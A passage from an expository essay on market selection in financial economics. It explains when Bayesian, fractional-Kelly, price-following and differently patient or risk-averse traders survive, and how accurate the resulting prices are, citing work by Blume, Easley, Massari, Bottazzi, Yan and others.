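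They also estimate how long such a Bayesian can expect to keep more than half of the market. For a coin, if the Bayesian's closest model has error ε, this time is at most of order 1/ε² against a rival with constant regret, 1/ε³ against one with logarithmic regret, and 1/ε⁴ against one whose regret grows like √T. With an error of one percentage point, these bounds are roughly ten thousand, a million and a hundred million rounds. A slightly wrong trader may therefore dominate for the whole period of interest, especially if its rivals learn slowly.

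One of their simulations shows this. The true chance of the first outcome was again 70%, and a Bayesian considered only 80%, 90% and 30%. Its rival was UCB (upper confidence bound), an algorithm that bets according to one model at a time and favours models that have done well or that it has rarely tried. UCB's list contained 70%, 90% and 30%. Over the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held half of the wealth about half of the time. In the second half of a million-round run, UCB held almost all of the wealth almost all of the time.

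UCB won because its list included the right model. When both traders considered the models 80%, 70% and 60%, the Bayesian drove UCB out of the market, because UCB never entirely stops trying inferior models and so its regret keeps growing. Two UCB traders with lists of three and four models ended up about equally rich, although the shorter list was an advantage early on.

A Bayesian sometimes stops mixing wrong models even though a mixture would do well. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a Bayesian considers only B's 50% and A's 70%. An even mixture of the two would be exactly right. But 50% is slightly closer to the truth in relative entropy, so the Bayesian ends up putting almost all their weight on it and betting like B.

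A trader who responds less strongly to evidence can avoid this. Massari (2020), in *On the survival of agents that under-react to information*, studies traders who move their weights only part of the way towards those given by Bayes' rule. A trader who moves halfway, starting from equal weights on two models, never has less than a quarter of the wealth of a Bayesian who started with the same models, weights and money, whatever the outcomes. With the 60% coin, the Bayesian vanishes, because the slower trader's weights never settle on one model and the forecasts stay closer to 60%. The slower trader's advantage depends on the truth lying between the models. If both traders considered only 70% and 80%, no mixture of the two would forecast the coin better than the 70% model alone.

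Research on selection among learning rules is at an early stage. Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani (2023) write that it is not yet known how wrong models affect the outcome when traders use many different rules.

A Bayesian with the right model can also fail by making random errors when updating. Easley and colleagues consider a trader who compares two models and keeps a running total of the evidence between them. In each round, the trader is equally likely to multiply the old total by 1 − η and the new evidence by 1 + η, or to do the reverse. Although the errors average zero, one of each kind multiplies the old total by (1 − η)(1 + η) = 1 − η², which is slightly less than 1. Old evidence therefore loses weight, so the trader's beliefs keep fluctuating with recent outcomes and regret grows in proportion to T.

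The theorem applies to errors of any size, but small errors may do little harm in practice. With errors of 1%, the weight of old evidence typically takes about 20,000 rounds to fall by a factor of e. A trader comparing 60% with 50% would collect about 400 points of evidence over that many rounds, enough to put almost all of their weight on the right model nearly all the time. They would still vanish eventually, but perhaps only after an enormous number of rounds.

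### When the odds change

So far the coin's odds have stayed the same. Now suppose the coin lands heads 80% of the time for the first 100 rounds and 20% of the time after that. Two traders start with equal wealth. One always puts the chance of heads at 80%, and the other always puts it at 20%.

Each head multiplies the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's by four, and each tail divides it by four. If the first 100 tosses include 80 heads, the ratio reaches 4^60, and the trader at 20% has less than one part in 10^36 of the money. That trader's probability is correct for every toss from then on, but regaining half of the wealth requires 60 more tails than heads, which takes about 100 rounds. For most of that time, the price of heads stays close to 80 cents.

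If a floor had kept the poorer trader's share at or above 0.1%, five more tails than heads would have been enough, which takes about eight rounds.

A single Bayesian who considers the same two models has the same problem, because the weights they give the models change exactly as the two traders' wealth does. Easley and colleagues prove that one change in the odds can make a Bayesian lose an amount proportional to T, even if they consider both the old and the new odds. In their example, the chance of one outcome is 75% for the first two thirds of the rounds and 25% for the rest. A Bayesian who considers both values still favours 75% at the end, and loses at least T/23 points in expectation. A Bayesian who considers every possible chance of heads has the same problem. After 100 rounds at 80% and 100 at 20%, they put the chance of heads at about 50%, because they too assume that the odds never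 change.

A fixed minimum share speeds up recovery, but it has a running cost. While the coin favours heads, the poorer trader's share is usually at the minimum of 0.1%. Each head would reduce it to about 0.025%, so the richer trader's money has to make up the difference. If one person ran both traders as a single fund, this would cost the fund about 0.045% of its wealth per round on average. After 10,000 rounds with no change in the odds, the fund would have about 1/90 of the wealth of someone who had known them.

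The first remedy that Easley and colleagues propose avoids this by making the minimum shrink over time. A Bayesian with K models starts with equal weights. After round t, the Bayesian applies Bayes' rule as usual, then adds 1/t² to every weight and rescales:

new weight = (weight from Bayes' rule + 1/t²) / (1 + K/t²).

No weight can then fall below 1/(t² + K). The sum of 1/t² over all rounds is finite, so the total cost is also finite when the odds never change. With two models, the trader always has at least a twentieth as much wealth as someone who started with the same amount and knew the odds.

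After a change, the right model starts with a small weight, but not an exponentially small one. In the coin example, the model at 20% has a weight of at least about 1/10,000 after 100 rounds, so it catches up in about 11 rounds. If the change came after 10,000 rounds, it would catch up in about 22 rounds, compared with about 10,000 for an ordinary Bayesian. If the odds change a few times, then with high probability the trader's regret relative to someone who knew the timing and the odds in advance is at most proportional to log T times the number of periods. Other online-learning algorithms also have logarithmic regret when the odds change, but their regret keeps growing even when nothing changes. The new method works only if the odds in every period are on the trader's list.

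The second remedy is for traders who suspect that the truth isn't on their list. Such a trader bets as a Bayesian while simulating a no-regret algorithm, and tracks how far the Bayesian bets have fallen behind it in log growth. If the gap passes a threshold, the trader switches to the algorithm for good. According to the Bayesian's own beliefs, no other strategy has higher expected log growth, so a very large gap is evidence against the whole list. The threshold grows slightly faster than √t, to allow for bad luck.

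Someone who plans to bet for T rounds can set the threshold so that, if the truth is on the list, the chance of a mistaken switch is at most 1/T and expected regret stays constant as T grows. If the truth is not on the list, regret exceeds the no-regret algorithm's by at most about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

This second guarantee does little to protect a trader's wealth. Suppose the Bayesian who considered 80%, 90% and 30% when the truth was 70% plans to bet for a million rounds, with equal starting weights and a minimum stake of 10% on each outcome. They lose about 0.028 points a round and wouldn't switch until about round 560,000. Long before then, a rival who had used a good no-regret algorithm from the start would hold almost all the wealth. Switching would still improve the Bayesian's later forecasts, so the rule is more useful for forecasting than for staying rich.

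### What this means for a reasoner

The same difference matters to anyone using a market as a model of reasoning. The learner who considered every possible probability of heads ended up with 1/81 of an informed trader's wealth, but lost only 4.4 points over 10,000 tosses, or less than 0.0005 a toss. Its forecasts were excellent by ordinary standards. The difference in wealth is large because gains and losses compound. Easley and colleagues note that where payoffs add up instead, as in many models of auctions and retail pricing, a slow learner can keep earning money without facing extinction.

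Starting with narrow, correct assumptions helps a trader get rich in a compounding market, but an ignorant reasoner doesn't know which narrow assumptions are correct. In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley ask how traders could come to know the truth, or even give it positive probability, and answer that "it cannot be derived from learning", because the prior is part of the model of how traders learn. A trader who happened to start with the right three models may end up far richer than one who started with an open mind, and one could not tell from their wealth which of them had the better way of forming beliefs.

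A reasoner could include both kinds of trader. If a narrow trader and an open-minded one each start with half of the money, the market's log loss is at most 0.69 points higher than that of whichever trader does better. The open-minded trader's poverty then does no harm while the narrow trader's assumptions hold. If those assumptions later fail, the time to recover depends on how large the wealth gap has become. In the die example, the learner was 180 million times poorer than the informed trader, but that is only 19 points of log wealth. If the learner gained 0.1 points a round on the informed trader, it would catch up in about 190 rounds.

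The danger is greater for a trader whose beliefs are wrong now but will be right later. This trader falls behind by a fixed amount every round, so its recovery time grows in proportion to how long the old conditions lasted. Letting wealth move freely among the traders is therefore not enough for a reasoner that expects conditions to change. The reasoner must also keep the losing traders from becoming too poor, and accept whatever disadvantage this brings while conditions stay the same.

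## Where the price goes when no trader is right

C won the coin market because C knew the odds. Without C, the only bettors are A, who puts the chance of heads at 70%, and B, who puts it at 50%. If they start with equal wealth, their errors cancel and the price of heads is 60 cents, which is correct.

The price starts out exactly right but doesn't stay there. B's relative entropy is slightly lower than A's, so the ratio of A's wealth to B's halves about every 283 tosses on average. In the long run, B owns everything and the price settles at 50 cents, which is wrong.

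Both beliefs are ten percentage points from the truth, and B wins by a very small margin. If the coin landed heads 60.3% of the time, A would win instead, and the price would go to 70 cents. The margin is so small that, through luck, A still has about a 28% chance of being richer after 10,000 tosses. Luck also pushes the price away from the truth long before B's advantage shows. After only 100 tosses, the price has about a three in four chance of being more than five cents from 60.

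Selection by wealth finds the best single trader, which may be much worse than the best combination of traders. The earlier guarantee still holds, so the market's total log loss is never more than 0.69 points above B's. But over 10,000 tosses, B's expected loss is about 200 points higher than that of someone who says 60% every time, and the market does barely better than B.

Bayesian statistics has the same limitation, as with the Bayesian who considered only 50% and 70%. *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) responds to a paper in which Bayesian averaging performed worst among several methods of combining models. Minka argues that Bayesian averaging is "soft model selection", which assumes that one of the models is true and averages them only while it is unclear which one. Other methods combine models better because they add new hypotheses to the list. In the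 coin market, that would mean adding a trader whose belief is the average of A's and B's. If this trader started with 1% of the money, the market's total loss would be at most 4.6 points above that trader's, so adding the trader would reduce the market's loss by nearly 200 points over 10,000 tosses.

### Betting on a blend of belief and price

A and B can also keep the price near 60 cents without a third trader, by betting less. In fractional Kelly betting, a trader stakes a fixed fraction c of the full Kelly amount, which is equivalent to a full Kelly bet on a blended belief:

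blended belief = c × own belief + (1 − c) × price.

Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest a reason for choosing a particular c. If a trader's belief rests on 20 observations, and they think the price reflects 80 others, c should be 20/(20 + 80), or a fifth. When everyone uses the same c, the price is still the wealth-weighted average of the traders' own beliefs. When traders use different values of c, each trader's belief is weighted by their wealth multiplied by their c.

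Suppose A and B both bet half the Kelly amount. The table shows what happens when one of them has almost all the money and so controls the price.

| Richer trader | Price of heads | A's blended belief | B's blended belief | Average change in relative wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 cents | 70% | 60% | B gains 2.3% a toss |
| B | 50 cents | 60% | 50% | A gains 2.0% a toss |

In both cases, the poorer trader's blended belief is exactly right, so the poorer trader recovers. Neither can eliminate the other.

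A doesn't need to be this cautious. When B controls the price, A gains as long as A's blended belief has a lower relative entropy than 50% does. This is true for any blended belief between 50% and about 69.5%, so A survives with any fraction below about 97%. B's fraction doesn't affect whether A survives, and B survives in any case.

Survival alone doesn't make the price accurate. With half-Kelly bets, the price wanders over the whole range from 50 to 70 cents and spends about as much time near the ends as in the middle. Its average is close to 60 cents, but it is typically about five cents off. Smaller bets keep it closer to 60 cents. The next table gives approximate figures for this coin when both traders use the same fraction. The second column is the root-mean-square distance of the price from 60 cents. The third is the number of tosses it takes, on average, for a small error in the price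 to shrink to about a third of its size.

| Fraction of the Kelly amount | Typical error of the price | Tosses to correct an error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8 cents | 50 |
| 20% | 3.3 cents | 120 |
| 5% | 1.6 cents | 500 |
| 1% | 0.7 cents | 2,400 |

Small bets help because buying the underpriced side adds to the average growth of a trader's log wealth in proportion to the size of the bet, while the ups and downs of betting reduce that growth in proportion to the square of the bet. When bets are tiny, the second effect almost disappears, and whoever buys the underpriced side gets richer. If heads costs more than 60 cents, B gains and the price falls, and if it costs less, A gains and the price rises. But small bets also move wealth slowly, so a market of very cautious traders takes a long time to correct a bad starting price.

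### How accurate the price becomes

*Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Kets, Pennock and colleagues, 2014) simulates markets like this one. One trader put the probability at 30% and the other at 80%, while the true probability was 60%. Each market ran for 100,000 rounds. The researchers averaged wealth and prices over the last 10,000 rounds, and then over 1,000 runs.

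With full Kelly bets, only the trader who believed 80% survived, and the price went to 80 cents. When both traders bet 1% of the Kelly amount, both survived, and the average price matched the true 60%. The researchers then added a third trader, who believed 50%, and all three survived when betting 1% of the Kelly amount. As that fraction increased, the trader at 30% soon vanished, and with full Kelly bets only the trader at 50% was left.

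These results depend on the traders erring in opposite directions. Kets and colleagues prove that if the true probability is not strictly between the two traders' beliefs, the trader whose belief is closer to it ends up with all the wealth, and the price goes to that trader's belief. This holds however small the bets are. If A's only rival believed 80%, smaller bets could not bring the price below 70 cents.

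They conjectured from the simulations that the average price approaches the true probability as the fraction approaches zero. In the first market, the trader at 80% would then hold 60% of the wealth on average and the trader at 30% would hold 40%, which makes the price 60 cents.

Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, confirmed the conjecture using an approximation of the long-run distribution of wealth. But they found that for any fixed fraction, the average price is generally wrong, even over an unlimited number of rounds. They repeated the experiment with 1% bets, the same two beliefs and true probabilities from 35% to 75%, and took the final price from each of a million independent runs. For many of these probabilities, the average price differed from the truth by more than chance could explain, erring towards the trader with the lower relative entropy. Kets and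 colleagues had missed this because each price depends heavily on the ones before it, which made their margins of error too wide.

Bottazzi and Giachini also prove that when two such traders both survive, the price never settles and keeps returning arbitrarily close to each trader's belief. So unless the two beliefs are equally far from the truth, the price is sometimes further from it than the more accurate trader's belief is.

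Even the average price can be further from the truth than one trader's belief. In their example, the true probability is 20%, the traders believe 10% and 32%, and both bet 96% of the Kelly amount. The average price is 31.9 cents, which is further from 20 than the first trader's 10%. Whether the price or the belief is more accurate, though, depends on how one measures error. The relative entropy is 0.044 for the belief of 10%, 0.036 for the belief of 32%, and 0.0355 for the average price. The belief of 10% does worst because relative entropy heavily penalizes giving too low a probability to something that happens fairly often. They prove that the average price always has a lower relative entropy than either belief when both traders survive. In the published version, Bottazzi and Giachini (2019) accordingly conclude that the average price loses less information than any individual belief.

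They doubt that real bettors are cautious enough for the price to be nearly right. Economists measure caution with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for a Kelly bettor and between about 75 and 120 for someone who bets 1% of the Kelly amount. In a laboratory experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, no more than 6% of the subjects had a coefficient above 1.37. If people bet a more realistic half or quarter of the Kelly amount, the bias in the price is much larger. This objection applies to people, but someone who builds a reasoner out of programs can choose any fraction, and has to worry more about how slowly the price adjusts.

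### When traders learn from the price

A trader might deliberately treat the price as evidence instead of betting less. Dindo and Massari (2020), in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, study traders who do this naively. Each trader has a fixed opinion about the odds and averages it with the market's view, using weights that never change. For a trader who maximizes expected log wealth, this is the same as fractional Kelly betting. The model also covers traders with other attitudes to risk, who plan their spending over an unlimited future. It assumes complete markets, bounded total resources, equally patient traders, and odds that stay the same from round to round.

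The main results measure the market's view as an average of the traders' beliefs, with weights that depend on their consumption and attitudes to risk. If all traders have log utility and total resources are constant, this average is the price. Dindo and Massari ask when this average is more accurate than the best trader's beliefs, judged by average relative entropy.

In the main example, the true probability is 50%, and the traders' opinions are 40% and 70%. A mixture with two thirds of the weight on the 40% opinion would be exactly right. Whether the market benefits from this mixture depends on how much weight each trader gives to their own opinion.

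- If both give it a weight of 20%, both survive and the price is more accurate than either opinion. When the trader at 40% controls the price, the other one bets as if the probability were 46%, and so gains.
- If the trader at 70% raises that weight to 90%, they bet as if the probability were 67% when the price is 40 cents. This is worse than 40%, so they vanish and the price goes to 40 cents.
- If the trader at 40% ignores the price, while the other gives their own opinion a weight of 20%, both survive. But on average, the price is only as accurate as the opinion of 40%.

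The equation behind the log-loss guarantee explains the last case. If the market's log loss per round stayed below a full Kelly bettor's, the bettor's share of the wealth would shrink toward zero. So if the bettor survives, the price can't be more accurate than the bettor in the long run. In a market of two, the price can be more accurate than the better trader's opinion only if that trader bets less than the full Kelly amount.

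The market's view can be more accurate than every trader's opinion only if some mixture of those opinions is more accurate than the best one, and at least one trader learns from the market. The market's view can't beat the best opinion if a trader already knows the odds, or if there are only two outcomes and all the traders err in the same direction.

Dindo and Massari call market accuracy a self-fulfilling prophecy. If the opinions of some group of traders can be mixed to give the truth, the market's view approaches the truth as the weight those traders give their own opinions approaches zero, whatever the other traders believe and however the money is divided at the start. In simulations with opinions of 40% and 70%, prices clustered more tightly around 50 cents as the weight fell from 20% to 5% and then to 0.1%.

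But the weight must stay above zero. If every trader relied entirely on the price, nothing would determine it. The traders' stubbornness keeps their different opinions in the market, and selection can then balance them well.

### When following the price makes things worse

A trader who copies old prices loses this stubbornness. In one of Bottazzi and Giachini's examples, trader C starts with their own belief but adopts the last price as their belief from the second round on, while trader A never changes their mind. Suppose they have equal wealth, C starts with the correct belief of 60%, and A believes 70%. The first price is then 65 cents. C now believes 65%, so the next price is about 67 cents. Each price lies between the last one and A's 70%, so the price climbs to 70 cents however the coin lands. If C had kept the original belief, C would have won and the price would have gone to 60 cents.

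When two fractional Kelly traders set the price, a trader who copies the last price and is too small to affect it makes money on average in every case that Bottazzi and Giachini calculated. Copying causes problems when the copier has enough money to move the price.

Blending with the current price can also do harm if traders are bolder than Kelly bettors. Dindo and Massari (2019), in a longer working-paper version of *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies*, simulated four such traders, with a risk aversion of 0.5 and a true probability of 50%. Two had moderate opinions, 40% and 70%, and gave them a weight of only 5%. The other two had extreme opinions, 20% and 80%, and gave them a weight of 20%. In one run, the moderate traders took over the market, and the price was more accurate than any of the four opinions. In another run with the same settings, the extreme traders got rich early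 and made the price inaccurate. The moderate traders followed that price closely and vanished, and the final price was less accurate than the opinion of 40%.

The published paper proves that this can't happen if the traders who matter in the long run are at least as cautious as Kelly bettors and give little enough weight to their own opinions. So learning from the price is safe only under conditions that a trader may be unable to check.

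### Comparing a trader with the whole market

Predicting which traders will vanish is harder when their beliefs depend on one another. The usual test compares traders two at a time, and a trader vanishes if any rival is more accurate. *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari, 2017) shows that a trader can pass this test against every rival and still vanish.

Massari's example has a fair coin and three Kelly bettors. One believes the chance of heads is a third, and another believes it is two thirds. The third copies the richer of the two, and uses 50% when they are tied. While one of them is ahead, the copier does exactly as well as the leader. But at each tie, the copier gives the actual outcome a probability of 50%, while the trader who takes the lead gives it two thirds. The copier's wealth relative to the leader's therefore falls by a quarter after every tie.

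With a fair coin, ties never stop happening. On average there are about 80 in 10,000 tosses, enough to reduce the copier's relative wealth to about one ten-billionth of what it was. Yet neither rival stays ahead of the copier permanently. If heads outnumber tails by 100, the trader who favours tails is 2^100 times poorer than the leader, and therefore far poorer than the copier too. Each rival spends long periods behind the copier, but one of them is always richer than it.

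Massari's condition compares the trader with everyone at once. For Kelly bettors, it follows directly from Bayes' rule. Let Pᵢ be the probability that trader i gave to the whole sequence of outcomes so far, and wᵢ the trader's starting share. Then

share of trader i = wᵢPᵢ / (w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + …).

A trader vanishes if and only if Pᵢ becomes negligible compared with the average in the denominator. Massari proves that this test works for any finite number of equally patient traders with a wide range of attitudes to risk, if markets are complete and total resources are bounded. The test requires no assumptions about the direction of the traders' errors or about the true odds. It can fail when there is a continuum of traders.

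The example also shows that judging forecasts one toss at a time can be misleading. Measured by relative entropy, the copier's forecasts are never less accurate than either rival's, and they are exactly right whenever there is a tie. A test that Blume and Easley proposed in 2006, which adds up the expected accuracy of individual forecasts, would predict that the copier takes over the market. The copier corresponds to a reasoner who always uses the hypothesis with the best record so far. If the lead keeps changing, such a reasoner eventually does much worse than one who keeps all the hypotheses and weights them by their records.

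Following the market is safer than following its richest member. A Kelly bettor whose belief always equals the price never makes a net bet, and so keeps the same share of the wealth forever. With other attitudes to risk, a market follower's share can change. Massari shows this for markets where the lead among the other traders keeps changing, their beliefs stay distinct, and everyone has the same attitude to risk. In these markets, the follower eventually owns everything if the traders are more cautious than Kelly bettors, and vanishes if they are bolder. The difference comes from saving, not from the follower's forecasts. When traders see bets they consider mispriced, bolder ones save more than the follower does and more cautious ones save less.

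## How saving, risk and luck let inaccurate traders survive

A, B and C all reinvested the same fraction of their wealth, and nearly every trader so far has followed Kelly's rule or a scaled-down version of it. In most of the economists' models, traders also choose how much to spend and save, and some dislike risk more than others. Differences in saving and attitudes to risk can keep an inaccurate trader in the market, and sometimes that trader ends up with all the market's wealth.

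### Patience against accuracy

Alvaro Sandroni proved the central theorem in 2000 for one kind of economy in which some traders have correct beliefs. Blume and Easley extended it in 2006 to any complete market in which total resources stay between fixed limits.

Each trader in these models has an income and plans their spending over an unlimited future. The extra satisfaction from spending one more dollar, called marginal utility, falls as a trader spends more. Traders also discount the future. With a discount factor of 0.95, satisfaction in the next round counts 95% as much as the same satisfaction now.

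Take one possible sequence of t outcomes, and let π be today's price for a dollar to spend after that sequence. A trader who plans well chooses their spending so that

(discount factor)^t × (their probability for the sequence) × (their marginal utility) = k × π,

where k is a constant that depends on how rich the trader is. If the two sides differed for some sequence, the trader could gain by moving a dollar of spending to or from it. Everyone in a complete market faces the same π, so it cancels when we divide B's equation by C's:

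B's marginal utility / C's marginal utility = constant × (C's discount factor / B's discount factor)^t × (C's probability / B's probability).

If the right-hand side grows without limit, then either B's marginal utility grows without limit or C's falls to zero. C's can't fall to zero, because C can't spend more than the total available, which is bounded. So B's marginal utility grows without limit, which happens only if B's spending falls to zero, meaning that B vanishes.

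For independent coin tosses, the law of large numbers turns this into a simple score, which Blume and Easley call the survival index:

survival index = log(discount factor) − relative entropy.

A trader vanishes if anyone else has a higher index. Among equally patient traders, the more accurate one wins. But a less accurate trader can survive by being more patient. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, B, who believes the chance is 50%, can outlast C, who knows the true probability, if B is sufficiently more patient.

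| | C | B |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of heads | 60% | 50% |
| Discount factor | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Log of the discount factor | −0.0513 | −0.0202 |
| Relative entropy | 0 | 0.0201 |
| Survival index | −0.0513 | −0.0403 |

If both traders have logarithmic utility, C spends 5% of their wealth each round and B spends 2%. C wins money from B on average, but spends it faster than it comes in. If they start with equal wealth and 60% of the tosses land heads, B is three times as rich as C after 100 tosses and about 57,000 times as rich after 1,000. The price of heads approaches 50 cents, although C knew the right price from the start. B would end up richer than C with any discount factor above about 0.969.

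When two traders tie for the highest index, the outcome depends on luck. If A and B were equally patient and the coin landed heads about 60.3% of the time, the ratio of their wealth would follow a random walk with no trend. Each would repeatedly come arbitrarily close to owning everything, and the price would swing between 50 and 70 cents forever. Blume and Easley show that with four or more outcomes and unequal patience, a tied trader can vanish if their beliefs lie, in a certain geometric sense, in the middle of the other tied traders' beliefs.

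### Why attitudes to risk drop out

The survival index does not include a trader's attitude to risk. The shape of the trader's utility function affects how quickly spending falls as marginal utility rises, but spending still falls to zero if marginal utility grows without limit.

For a trader with a constant relative risk aversion of γ, marginal utility is proportional to 1/c^γ, where c is spending. Suppose B and C are equally patient and C has nearly all the wealth. B's spending then falls at an average rate of 2.0%/γ per toss. If B is a Kelly bettor, with γ = 1, B's spending halves about every 34 tosses. If γ = 5, B bets less and loses more slowly, so halving takes about 172 tosses.

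Now suppose C is the cautious trader, with γ = 5, and B is a Kelly bettor who controls the price. C makes only small bets against the 50-cent price, but C's spending still rises by about 0.4% a toss, so C eventually wins, though caution makes it take longer.

This seems to contradict Blume and Easley's 1992 model, in which a trader who knew the true probabilities could lose everything by disliking risk. Massari points out that traders in the earlier model chose how to divide their investments but did not choose the best amount to save, while traders in the later model chose both together.

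The theorem also covers traders who learn, because it uses only the probability each trader gave to the whole sequence. The same equation implies that which Bayesian traders survive depends on how many parameters each must estimate.

### Growth brings risk attitudes back

The proof works only if total resources have a ceiling. Otherwise, C's marginal utility could fall to zero because C kept getting richer, and B would not have to vanish. In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008), the economist Hongjun Yan studies a growing economy where investors disagree about the average growth rate. An investor survives only if they have the lowest value of an index that combines accuracy, patience and risk aversion.

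We can derive the index from the same condition as before. Let ρ be the rate at which an investor discounts the future, so that 2% a year corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.98. Let μ be the true average growth rate, μ̂ the rate the investor believes in, and σ the volatility of growth. The price π is the same for everyone, so the quantity

c^γ × e^(ρt) / (the investor's probability for what happened)

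must also be the same for everyone, up to a constant, when we measure that probability relative to the true one. If an investor keeps a steady share of the economy, their spending grows at the long-run rate μ − σ²/2, and this quantity grows at the rate

ρ + γ(μ − σ²/2) + ½((μ̂ − μ)/σ)².

That is Yan's index. An investor with a higher index than another investor can match the common quantity only if their spending grows more slowly than the economy, so their share falls to zero. The last term of the index is the relative entropy per year, which depends on how large the investor's error about the growth rate is relative to the volatility.

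The table gives the index for four investors in an economy that grows by 2% a year on average with a volatility of 3%.

| Investor | ρ | γ | Believed growth | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2% | 3 | 2% | 7.87% |
| Optimistic | 2% | 3 | 2.5% | 9.25% |
| Optimistic, more patient | 0.5% | 3 | 2.5% | 7.75% |
| Optimistic, less risk-averse | 2% | 2 | 2.5% | 7.30% |

The accurate investor beats an optimist with the same preferences, but loses to one whose discount rate is 1.5 points lower and to one who is modestly less risk-averse. If all four traded together, the less risk-averse optimist would end up with all the wealth. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* concludes that slight differences in preferences can let an irrational investor dominate, even one whose beliefs stay far from the truth.

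Blume and Easley argue that "risk aversion" is a misleading name for what matters here, because γ in these utility functions also measures how strongly a person wants steady spending over time. Someone with a high γ who expects the economy to grow wants to enjoy some of that growth early, so they save less. They would do the same if the growth involved no risk. If total resources were shrinking fast enough, the trader with the higher γ would have the advantage.

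Selection in Yan's model is also very slow. If the accurate investor and the optimist with the same preferences in the economy above both had γ = 1, the ratio of the optimist's spending to the accurate investor's would halve about every 50 years on average. With γ = 5, halving would take about 250 years. If the two started level, luck would still give the optimist a 28% chance of being ahead after 50 years and a 9% chance after 250. Based on his own calibrations, Yan called the process "excessively slow".

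Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, adds learning to a model of this kind. Investors can't observe the growth rate, so they estimate it from the economy's output and a public signal. The most accurate investor wins if they differ only in their beliefs about average growth, but is harder to identify if they differ in how much they trust the signal. An investor who wrongly treats an informative signal as pure noise can survive while one who greatly overestimates its value vanishes.

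Muraviev also shows that the interest rate and the reward for bearing risk eventually match those in an economy where the survivor is the only investor. So if the survivor's beliefs are wrong, long-run prices reflect the error. The error in prices is harder to define here than in the coin market. When total wealth is uncertain, securities that pay in bad times cost more because people want protection, and the right premium depends on whose attitude to risk one uses. Blume and Easley therefore define correct prices only for economies where total wealth is constant.

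### Getting rich by taking too much risk

An older argument is that overconfidence itself can help traders survive. In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) model "noise traders", people who trade on worthless information or mistaken beliefs, as misjudging how variable asset returns are. Those who underestimate the risk of a particular asset buy too much of it, and because riskier investments pay more on average, they earn higher expected returns than rational investors. De Long and colleagues conclude that such traders can come to hold a high share of total wealth with probability close to one, even though they take excessive risks and spend more.

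High expected returns don't guarantee survival, as the example of Kelly's gambler showed. De Long and colleagues accept that an individual noise trader's share of wealth eventually falls, but they argue that noise traders as a group can still prosper, because a small, lucky fraction gets rich fast enough to raise the group's total.

Blume and Easley answer with a simpler market in which each trader bets on their own coin at even money. Suppose every coin lands heads 60% of the time and nobody spends anything. Informed traders put 60% of their money on heads and 40% on tails. Overconfident traders think heads has a 90% chance and put 90% of their money on it.

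| | Informed | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of expected wealth per toss | 4% | 16% |
| Growth of typical wealth per toss | 2% | −25% |
| Expected wealth after 100 tosses, from $1 | $50 | $2.8 million |
| Wealth after exactly 60 heads in 100 tosses, from $1 | $7.50 | practically nothing |

About nine tenths of that $2.8 million comes from the chance of getting 90 or more heads in 100 tosses, which happens to about one trader in 40 billion. With infinitely many overconfident traders, some always have such luck, and the group gets richer than the informed group. With any fixed number, the luck needed to keep up soon becomes too rare. By about the 200th toss, a million overconfident traders would typically have less money in total than a million informed ones.

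De Long and colleagues in effect let the number of traders go to infinity before letting time pass. Blume and Easley fix the number of traders first, because real economies have finitely many, and find that the noise traders eventually vanish. This refutes De Long and colleagues' claim that noise traders survive in the long run, but a very large group of them can still stay ahead for a while.

Their other objection is that prices in the 1991 model don't respond to the traders. In the coin market, heads contracts stay at 50 cents however much the overconfident traders bet. If all the traders bet on the same coin and the overconfident ones controlled the price, heads would cost about 90 cents. An informed trader could then buy tails for 10 cents, and their typical wealth would grow by about 36% a toss. The 1991 model therefore shows that taking too much risk can pay when someone else sets the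 prices. It can't show whether the noise traders' beliefs would make prices wrong, because it assumes they don't affect prices.

An earlier (1990) paper by the same four economists does let noise traders influence prices, and they again earn higher expected returns. But that model takes the number of noise traders as given. As Blume and Easley note, it therefore can't show whether those traders would survive on their own earnings.

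### Losing the money but keeping an effect on prices

A trader who has almost no money left usually has almost no effect on prices. But Leonid Kogan, Stephen Ross, Jiang Wang and Mark Westerfield showed in 2006 that an irrational trader in this position can still affect prices in a model where people trade throughout but consume only on a final date.

Very unlikely events make this possible. For example, suppose two Kelly bettors start with equal wealth and bet on a fair coin. One knows the odds, and the other thinks the chance of heads is 60%. If half of 1,000 tosses land heads, the second bettor ends up with about a billionth of the money, so the price of a bet on the next toss is almost exactly fair.

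Another contract pays only if the next 120 tosses all land heads. The inaccurate bettor thinks this is about three billion times as likely as it is. The price is still the wealth-weighted average of the two beliefs, so the contract costs about five times its correct price. As the bettor gets poorer, it takes a longer run of heads to distort the price as much, but some contract will always be overpriced because of the bettor's bets.

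This hardly matters for a coin, since a contract on 120 heads in a row is worth almost nothing at either price. It matters more when a large part of an ordinary asset's value comes from extremely unlikely events, for example because the asset would pay enormous amounts if they happened, or because people would then badly need money.

Kogan and colleagues (2017), in *Market selection*, later gave separate necessary and sufficient conditions for surviving and for affecting prices. Their setting is much more general, with few restrictions on traders' beliefs, utility functions or incomes. A trader can survive without affecting prices. For example, a Kelly bettor who always adopts the market's price does this.

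In these economies, prices can be wrong even when accurate traders win all the wealth. Traders who have lost their wealth are much less likely to distort the price of an asset that pays in the next round than the price of one whose value depends on remote events.

### Separating risk from timing

With the utility functions used so far, γ measures both a trader's dislike of risk and their dislike of uneven spending over time. These attitudes can differ, since someone may avoid gambling but be happy to live cheaply for ten years if the return on saving is good. Economists measure the second attitude by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is how strongly a person shifts spending between dates when the return on saving changes. In the standard model, this elasticity always equals 1/γ. "Recursive" preferences, developed by Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin among others, let risk aversion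 and the elasticity vary separately.

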